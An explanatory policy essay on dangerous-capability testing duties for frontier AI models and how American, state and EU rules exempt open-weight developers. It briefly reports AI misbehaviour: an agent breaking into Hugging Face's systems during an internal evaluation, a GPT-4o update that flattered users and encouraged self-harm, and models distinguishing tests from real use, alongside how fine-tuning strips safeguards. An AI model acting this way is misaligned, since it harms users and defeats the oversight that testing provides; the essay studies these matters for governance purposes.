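# Tiered testing duties for frontier AI and the exemption of open-weight developers

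## What testing duties and open-weight release are

A testing duty is a requirement to have an AI model assessed for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Some testing duties are legally binding, and others are voluntary promises by companies. They apply mainly to frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Governments tend to sort developers or models into tiers, each with its own duties. Open-weight models complicate this scheme because their developers let anyone download them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes both special requirements for such models, such as more rigorous testing before release, and special exemptions, such as relief from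 reporting to regulators.

### Weights, compute and access

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs a very large number of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The weights store what the model has learned. They can be copied as easily as any other file, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

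Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a leading model, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference compute is the computing used to run the finished model on a task. It has become more important because newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics, programming and science. The developer uses the training compute before release, but users choose how much inference compute to use for each task, and the developer cannot control that choice once they have downloaded the weights.

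Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. Some keep a model entirely to themselves. Others offer it through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Some API providers also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. In all these cases the model is closed, because its weights stay with the developer. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

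People often call open-weight models "open source", usually inaccurately. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets people use, study, change and share it. Most open-weight developers withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions to use, as Meta does with Llama. The difference matters little for dangerous capabilities. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that licence restrictions on a downloaded model are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. The difference matters more for science, since a researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its origin needs the data as well as the weights.

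### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates how far a model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. METR, a research organisation that also tests models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the most common concerns were help with biological weapons (which many companies group with chemical ones), cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some policies add autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other servers and earn the money to keep running there.

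Testing methods vary by field. In biology, evaluators ask the model expert-written questions and compare its answers with those of specialists. They also run uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, for example, only the internet. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helped. In cybersecurity, evaluators can give the model the capture-the-flag exercises that human security staff train on, which involve finding hidden information or getting past a defence. To test autonomy, evaluators give an AI agent (a model equipped with tools such as a web browser) a long task and record how much of it the agent finishes unaided.

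The evaluator then compares the results with a threshold. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. More skilful prompting might have drawn out more, and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Open weights widen the gap, because users can retrain the model after the test. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommend testing the worst case: the evaluator tampers with the model as an attacker would and measures what the altered version can do. OpenAI made a test of this kind on gpt-oss, the open-weight models that it released in August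 2025, and reported that maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its High thresholds. Practice is uneven, though. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Developers usually run the first tests. Outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR have also tested models before release, but with a closed model they depend on the access the developer grants. Once the weights are published, any laboratory with enough hardware can examine the model's internals, fine-tune it and check the developer's claims.

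Company policies typically provide for tests during training, before release and after release. Results from tests during training can still change what the developer builds. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay, argues that testing just before release is too late for some dangers, because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and employees or AI agents can do damage with it inside the company. It recommends testing before widespread internal use at the latest.

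If a test after release gives a bad result, the developer of a closed model can restrict it or take it offline, while the developer of an open-weight model can only warn others and publish a safer version. The last test before publication is therefore unusually important for open-weight models, which explains why some developers release in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

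### What the developer gives up

When developers release a model's weights, the most obvious loss is the power to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model still have their copies and can share them.

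A developer that releases a model's weights also stops seeing what people do with the model. Requests to a closed model pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A downloaded model may run on a laptop, on a company's own machines or on rented ones. If a specialised hosting company runs it, the developer and host may be able to agree on some monitoring, but nobody can monitor a private copy.

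The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw once for every user, but an open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version, which users may choose not to adopt. Many applications may be built on the same base model, so an unrepaired flaw can persist in all of them.

Finally, users can remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which further training can undo. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Where the modified weights are public, someone who lacks the skill to fine-tune a model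 can download them instead.

The most robust known defence is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. A user can still give the model the missing information when using it.

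The contrast with closed models is less sharp than this list suggests. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) points out that closed models can leak or be hacked, and that some run on the customer's own premises, where the developer cannot always cut off access. Customers have also used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models. The largest open-weight models, meanwhile, need substantial hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues see the risk of misuse at the frontier as concentrated among well-resourced actors. Still, a difference remains, because a developer can guard against theft and shut down a fine-tuning service that customers abuse, whereas publishing the weights always gives up control permanently.

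### What users gain

Releasing a model's weights gives users most of the control that the developer loses. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. It can also keep using a version that works, whatever the developer later decides. Providers of closed models regularly retire them, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that this has made some published research impossible to repeat.

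Open weights can also lower prices, because several companies can offer the same model and compete for customers. A small firm can build on training that it could not have paid for. At February 2024 cloud prices, training the open-weight Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million (3.3 million chip-hours at $1.80 each). Leading models now cost far more to develop.

Access to the weights also lets people study and modify a model. Some research into how models work internally requires this access, which an API does not give. Users have adapted open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, which a large supplier might not have prioritized. Computer-security teams can improve safety by running the models on their own systems to look for weaknesses.

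Developers of open models usually see little of the user feedback that helps closed rivals improve theirs, and releasing weights does little to reduce concentration in the market for advanced chips.

### Marginal risk

Whether these gains justify a release depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what other models and tools already pose. If an open-weight model only repeats facts about a pathogen that any web search would turn up, those answers add almost no risk, even if they look alarming on their own.

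Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk against that baseline, asks how easily society could build new defences, and states the remaining uncertainties. For automated searches for software flaws, the added risk looked low in February 2024, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people it was considerable, because fine-tuned open models had made the images easy for non-experts to produce. The judgement about software flaws applied to the models of that time and does not carry over to those of late 2026. The same researchers examined seven earlier misuse studies and found that six had left out parts of the analysis. These omissions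 leave the added risk unmeasured in those cases and do not show that it is small.

The same open-weight model could count as a negligible addition to risk against one baseline and a serious one against another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in tests before release, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge of dangerous biology, and that other open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. The new model therefore added little to what people could already download. It also scored close to the closed model, but comparing scores leaves out the filters and monitoring that surround a closed model. OpenAI's own threshold uses a still wider comparison, with the tools available in 2021.

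A baseline that moves with each release can also let risk build up unnoticed. If ten releases in a row each raise some risk by 5 per cent over the level before, no single increase looks alarming, but the total increase is 63 per cent. Bengio and colleagues warn of this accumulation, which counts against any rule that compares a new model only with its immediate predecessors.

### The question of exemption

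A testing duty normally falls on the developer, who has the model first and can act on the result. Publishing the weights removes most of the developer's ability to act later, but it lets outsiders run their own tests. The European Union's AI Act already reflects this kind of difference by partly exempting open models from its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues noted when the act was new. For a government to excuse the developer and still keep the capability under oversight, somebody else would have to test the model early enough for the result to matter, and somebody would need a way to act on a bad result when copies are already in circulation.

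## How laws and proposals sort developers into tiers

A government that wants frontier models tested must first decide which developers the duty covers. Thousands of firms and universities train AI models, and most of those models could not help anyone build a weapon, so legislators set thresholds and put heavier duties on the developers above them. Current laws and bills base these thresholds on training compute, the developer's finances, what the model can do in tests, or some mixture. The choice matters for open-weight developers because a threshold can exempt them even if it doesn't mention weights.

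### Compute, money and capability

Most laws first sort developers by training compute. Developers have to secure the chips for a large run well ahead, so they can tell before training begins whether a model will pass a threshold, and regulators can check their claims against the hardware and training time. Compute is also a fair guide to ability among models of the same generation, but two developers can get very different results from the same number of operations if one has better data or methods. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, to gain much of the large model's ability with little compute of its own. Thresholds also become outdated as methods improve and users apply more inference compute to finished models.

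A threshold based on revenue or spending spares firms that could not afford a compliance department, and accounts are easier to inspect than training runs. But neither revenue nor spending measures how dangerous a developer's models are. Revenue is the weaker guide, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and sell nothing, and an open-weight developer gives away what a closed rival charges for. Spending tracks serious development better, although someone still has to decide which salaries and data centres count as AI spending.

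Measured capability is the criterion that comes closest to what governments worry about, but a law cannot use test results to decide who must test unless somebody has already tested. A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one. In practice, laws and proposals mostly use compute or money to determine who must test, and then use the results to determine what the developer must do next.

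### Estimating a model's training compute

A simple formula gives a model's training compute to a useful approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more per weight. Only active parameters count because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

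The two most common thresholds in law, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, are far apart in practice. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes 6 × 49 billion, or about 2.9 × 10¹¹, operations per token, so the model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 340 trillion. A model with 500 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁶ after only 33 trillion. A developer of a mid-sized model can therefore pass the lower threshold with a large but feasible collection of text, while passing the higher one requires a much larger model, far more data or a great deal of further training.

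The formula works best for the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer rewards the good ones, adds operations that outsiders cannot easily count. Outsiders can make a rough estimate for an open-weight model, since they can count the parameters in the files and developers often announce the number of training tokens, but they have neither figure for most closed models.

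### Testing, publishing, auditing and reporting

Testing is only one of the duties a law in this field can impose. Several of the best-known laws require it indirectly or not at all, though people often describe all laws in the field as safety-testing laws.

A direct duty to test requires the developer to evaluate the model and record the result. A duty to publish a safety framework requires it to write down how it identifies dangerous capabilities, at what level it will act, and what it will do then. If the law also requires the developer to follow its framework, this is in effect a testing duty, but the developer chooses the tests and the pass mark. An audit may check only whether the developer followed its framework, or also whether the framework was good enough. Incident reporting applies only after something has gone wrong.

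Some of these duties suit open-weight developers better than others. Frameworks, audits and pre-release tests work the same way whether or not the weights are public. Incident reporting depends on the developer learning of the incident, and a developer that cannot see what its users do will often find out from news reports.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, has the most elaborate tiers in American legislation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their broader June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

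The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The draft prints the figure as "10 × 26", which would be 260, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the sponsors mean 10²⁶.) Any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer, whatever its income.

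Revenue and spending matter only above that level. A large frontier developer had gross revenues above $50 million over the preceding 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Affiliates' revenue and spending count too, and a developer must meet both thresholds. A laboratory that spent $30 billion on AI development over three years and took in $4 billion would therefore be a large frontier developer, but not a very large one. With the same spending and no revenue, it would stay in the bottom tier.

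Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. Every frontier developer must also tell the Department of Commerce about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

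Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must use it to assess whether each of their models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and this assessment is the first testing duty in the tiers. They must register with the department and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Each year they must also hire an independent auditor to check that they followed the framework.

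Only very large developers need a licensed independent verifier. The verifier goes further than the auditor by judging whether the developer's framework and precautions are adequate. Under the bill's standard, the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier sees unredacted records, reports at least every six months, and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first licence to comply. If the department used all its time, the earliest deadline would fall about eighteen months after enactment.

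In the bottom tier, a frontier developer below the bill's financial thresholds must report the risk assessments it made under its framework, but the bill does not require it to have a framework. As the bill is worded, such a developer could publish a truthful report that lists no assessments. The remaining safeguard is the Secretary's emergency power, which covers every frontier developer regardless of size. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then by renewable orders of up to 90 days. To act in time, the Secretary would need to know of the danger, and nobody in the bottom tier has a duty to look for it.

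The department must review the thresholds at least every two years and aim them at the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but it may only raise them. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover its developer.

The sponsors defend the tiers as a way to spare small firms. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin praises the bill for tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research, so that smaller innovators can avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". His description fits the upper two tiers, but the bottom tier has no investment test and would include a start-up that trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold.

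### The bill's progress

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Trahan has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement.

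The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would displace only weaker state rules, so the federal law would set a minimum standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed the outline, and that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, was drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also set a minimum standard.

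Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects both parties to push for frontier-model rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The tiers in H.R. 9925 are best read as a detailed design that a later bill may copy or change.

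### State laws, the EU and rival proposals

Some states already have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same pattern. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a closely related frontier-safety statute. The federal bill's original clause on state law targets all three. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had already warned that the June draft could displace the state laws on frontier developers.

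These laws lean towards disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but it sets no tests and requires no outside audit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. Utah's HB 286 was more moderate but also failed. It had the 10²⁶ threshold, a $500 million revenue tier and little more than published plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

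The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a binding duty to test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act is the only law here under which measured capability can determine who belongs in the top tier. A provider can argue that its model lacks the presumed capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

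Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its own proposed framework in June 2026. It covers developers of very large models only if they also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. Because either is enough, a laboratory with huge research spending and no sales would fall under Anthropic's rule, though it would escape the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act. The company later circulated a draft bill based on the framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require covered developers to test for serious risks and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge.

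On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter rules. Companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, and the government could block models that fail independent tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* judged the outline more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and quoted a congressman who thinks it does not go nearly far enough.

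Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, sets its thresholds for individual systems. It would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, in committee | Model above 10²⁶; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Report on each model and incident reports for all; framework and audit for large developers; licensed verifier for very large ones |
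| California SB 53 | In force | Model above 10²⁶; higher tier above $500 million annual revenue | Report on each model and incident reports; framework for the higher tier |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Model above 10²⁶; higher tier above $500 million annual revenue | Incident reports; framework for the higher tier |
| EU AI Act | In force | Model above 10²⁵, or designated by the Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
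| Anthropic's June framework | Company proposal, since turned into a draft bill | Very large models, and over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending a year | In the draft bill: testing, safety plan, outside review, incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, in committee | Over $100 million training cost and at least $500 million revenue from the system | Ability to shut the system down; incident reports |

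### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical developers all offer their models in both America and Europe. Developer A is a closed laboratory with $20 billion of annual revenue. It has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $30 billion on AI in three years. Developer B is an open-weight firm with $30 million of annual revenue and a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developer C is a chip company with large hardware sales. It publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent $4 billion on AI development in three years.

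| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Outside | Large |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Higher tier | Outside | Higher tier |
| EU AI Act | Must evaluate | Must evaluate | Must evaluate |
| Anthropic's June framework | Covered | Outside | Covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Outside | Outside |

A is covered everywhere, which is unsurprising, since the drafters had companies like it in mind.

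B is outside every American rule in the table. It is entirely exempt from the FRONTIER Act because its model is below 10²⁶ operations, so B is not a frontier developer and even the Secretary's emergency power does not cover it. But the model is only a fifth below that threshold. If B spent more than another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, it would enter the bottom tier, where it would have to publish a report and disclose incidents but would still have no clear duty to test. In Europe, the model is at eight times the threshold, and publishing the weights does not remove the duty to evaluate it.

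B's revenue is also a poor measure of what it can afford. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, B's training run takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $110 million, nearly four times its yearly revenue. Investors or a parent company must be paying. A firm that can spend $110 million on chips can probably also pay for a serious set of dangerous-capability tests.

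C's obligations depend heavily on how each bill is worded. The FRONTIER Act counts gross revenue from any source, so chip sales easily put C over the revenue threshold, and its AI spending then determines its tier. At $4 billion, it needs an auditor. If its spending passed $10 billion, it would also need a licensed verifier, even if the model stayed the same. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, C's training run meets the cost test at about $280 million, but C gives the model away, so the bill doesn't cover the system unless some operator earns $500 million from it. The same model could be covered if C sold it through an API.

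### Regulating companies rather than models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that duties should attach to companies rather than to models, with a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. One reason they give is that no simple property of a single model tracks its danger well, and training compute does so less and less. They also argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models.

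Events since then support the second argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. The breach began in an internal evaluation involving an unreleased model. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing, so it might not apply to the breach that preceded it by days. A rule addressed to the company could apply, because it could require secure test environments whether or not a finished product existed. The FRONTIER Act's duties on internal use are of that type.

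One objection to sorting developers by company size is that a small firm can publish a dangerous model. The objection has limited force for closed models, because serving a powerful model to millions of people takes a great deal of hardware, and a company that does so will soon have enough revenue or spending to meet any test of company size. It is stronger for open-weight models, because users and hosting companies supply the hardware once the weights are published. A small firm's model can then spread as widely as a large company's while the firm's revenue and spending stay small. Company size is therefore a poor guide to how far an open-weight model's effects will reach, though it still helps identify which developers can afford to comply.

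The cost of training is less of a barrier to developers that follow with better methods, or that train on a stronger model's answers, than to the first developer to reach a given capability. This weakens the argument advocates of company-based rules can make, that few small firms will get near the frontier because training there is expensive. A spending threshold of $1 billion would also leave B room for about nine training runs of the size it has already made.

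## Four ways of exempting open-weight developers

Developer B, the small open-weight firm in the last example, fell outside every American rule even without an exemption written for it. Exemptions that explicitly name open models differ in scope and in when they end.

| Exemption | Whom it excuses | When it ends | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright | Developers of all open-weight models, whatever the models can do | Only if the rule changes | US voluntary testing framework of August 2026, as reported |
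| Conditional | Developers of open-weight models below a stated level of capability, compute or risk | When the model passes that level | EU AI Act, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) |
| From single duties | Developers of open-weight models, but only from duties that do not fit public weights | It does not end, and all other duties apply throughout | California's SB 1047 (vetoed); FRONTIER Act (bill) |
| By size | Any developer below a compute, revenue or spending threshold | When the developer or its model passes the threshold | FRONTIER Act, SB 53, RAISE Act |

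### The American executive order

The most prominent outright exemption is in a voluntary programme. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

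The departments also had to design a voluntary framework in the same 60 days. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and can help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to those partners, although some press accounts say they come before public release.

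Participation under the order is voluntary, and nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. That clause protects open and closed developers alike, and the order never mentions open weights. As written, a company about to publish a model's weights could ask for a ruling and hand over the model like any other developer. The order gives access to the government first, partners next and the public last, which works only if the developer controls access at each step. An open-weight developer has that control until it publishes the weights. Z.AI, for example, let security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it released the weights.

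### The unpublished framework

The exemption comes from a separate document, the framework. A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished it by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Almost everything known about its contents therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

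Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account. Its sources said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". They also said it excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. During the 30-day review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close to the public release as possible.

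If this account is right, the framework is narrower than the order. The order bases coverage on a model's results in classified cyber tests, and the reported definition adds a condition about how the developer releases the model. Open-weight models would therefore be exempt from the programme outright, whatever their test results.

Early reports differed on which open-weight models were exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that the exemption covered those made by US companies. A Bloomberg story, published in The Straits Times as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reported that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt too. Both can be true, since a definition limited to closed models excludes open ones from any country. Exempting the Chinese models probably changed little in practice, because the framework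 depends on cooperation and a Chinese laboratory has little reason to give American intelligence officials an unreleased model. A lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models.

On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). That is a plausible motive for the exemption, but his remarks do not confirm its wording.

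Because the programme is voluntary, the exemption does not relieve open-weight developers of any obligation. However, the government gives up an organised way to see their models before release. It can still test them after release without anyone's permission, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with several DeepSeek models in 2025, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

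### Whether the exemption still stands

Within a day, there were signs that the exemption might not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal, cited people familiar with the 4 August meeting who said that officials were considering extending testing to open-weight models. On 12 August Wired, citing sources and a White House official, reported that the administration planned to include open models once they reached the level of the strongest closed ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) carried the news the next day.

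The plan would make the outright exemption conditional. Wired expected the change in the coming months, but a Russian account of its story, *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), stressed that the White House had published no revised text, thresholds or list of models and had not explained how foreign developers would take part.

No one had publicly announced the extension by early December 2026. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra, but Astra is a closed model.

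The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, including internal controls during training and deployment, and outside audits. Several signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published model weights. The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's account of the 3 December meeting does not mention open models. Because Nvidia signed the accord, an auditor who monitors "model safety" there might well look at its open models, but this would not extend the August framework.

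The exclusion reported in August probably still applies, but officials can amend an unpublished document without telling anyone outside the programme. Meanwhile, open-weight developers have been building their own tests. On 1 December Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools it built with Microsoft and other partners to find and reduce a model's risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports. Each developer decides whether to use the tools and what to do about the results.

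### The European exemption

The EU AI Act exempts open models from some duties and withdraws the exemption when a model poses systemic risk. To see what the exemption is worth, it helps to start with the duties it leaves out. Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations;
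- give the companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Article 54(6) removes a foreign provider's duty to appoint a representative in the EU on the same terms. The copyright and training-data duties remain because, according to the recitals (the Act's introductory explanations), a published model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

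Below the level of systemic risk, the Act does not require providers to test for dangerous capabilities, whether their models are open or closed. A closed provider must document the evaluations it has carried out, and an open one need not. Above that level, both exemptions end, and Article 55 requires every provider to evaluate its model and reduce the risks. The European exemption is thus conditional in form, but it covers only paperwork and sets no precedent for exempting open-weight developers from testing.

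The exemption exists because published weights and architecture already give outsiders much of what the documentation would have told them. Publishing them does not make a dangerous model safer, so the exemption ends once a model presents systemic risk. The recitals state that openness alone is not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of such a model. They also note that compliance may be harder to secure after an open release, which is why the authorities want early notice of these models.

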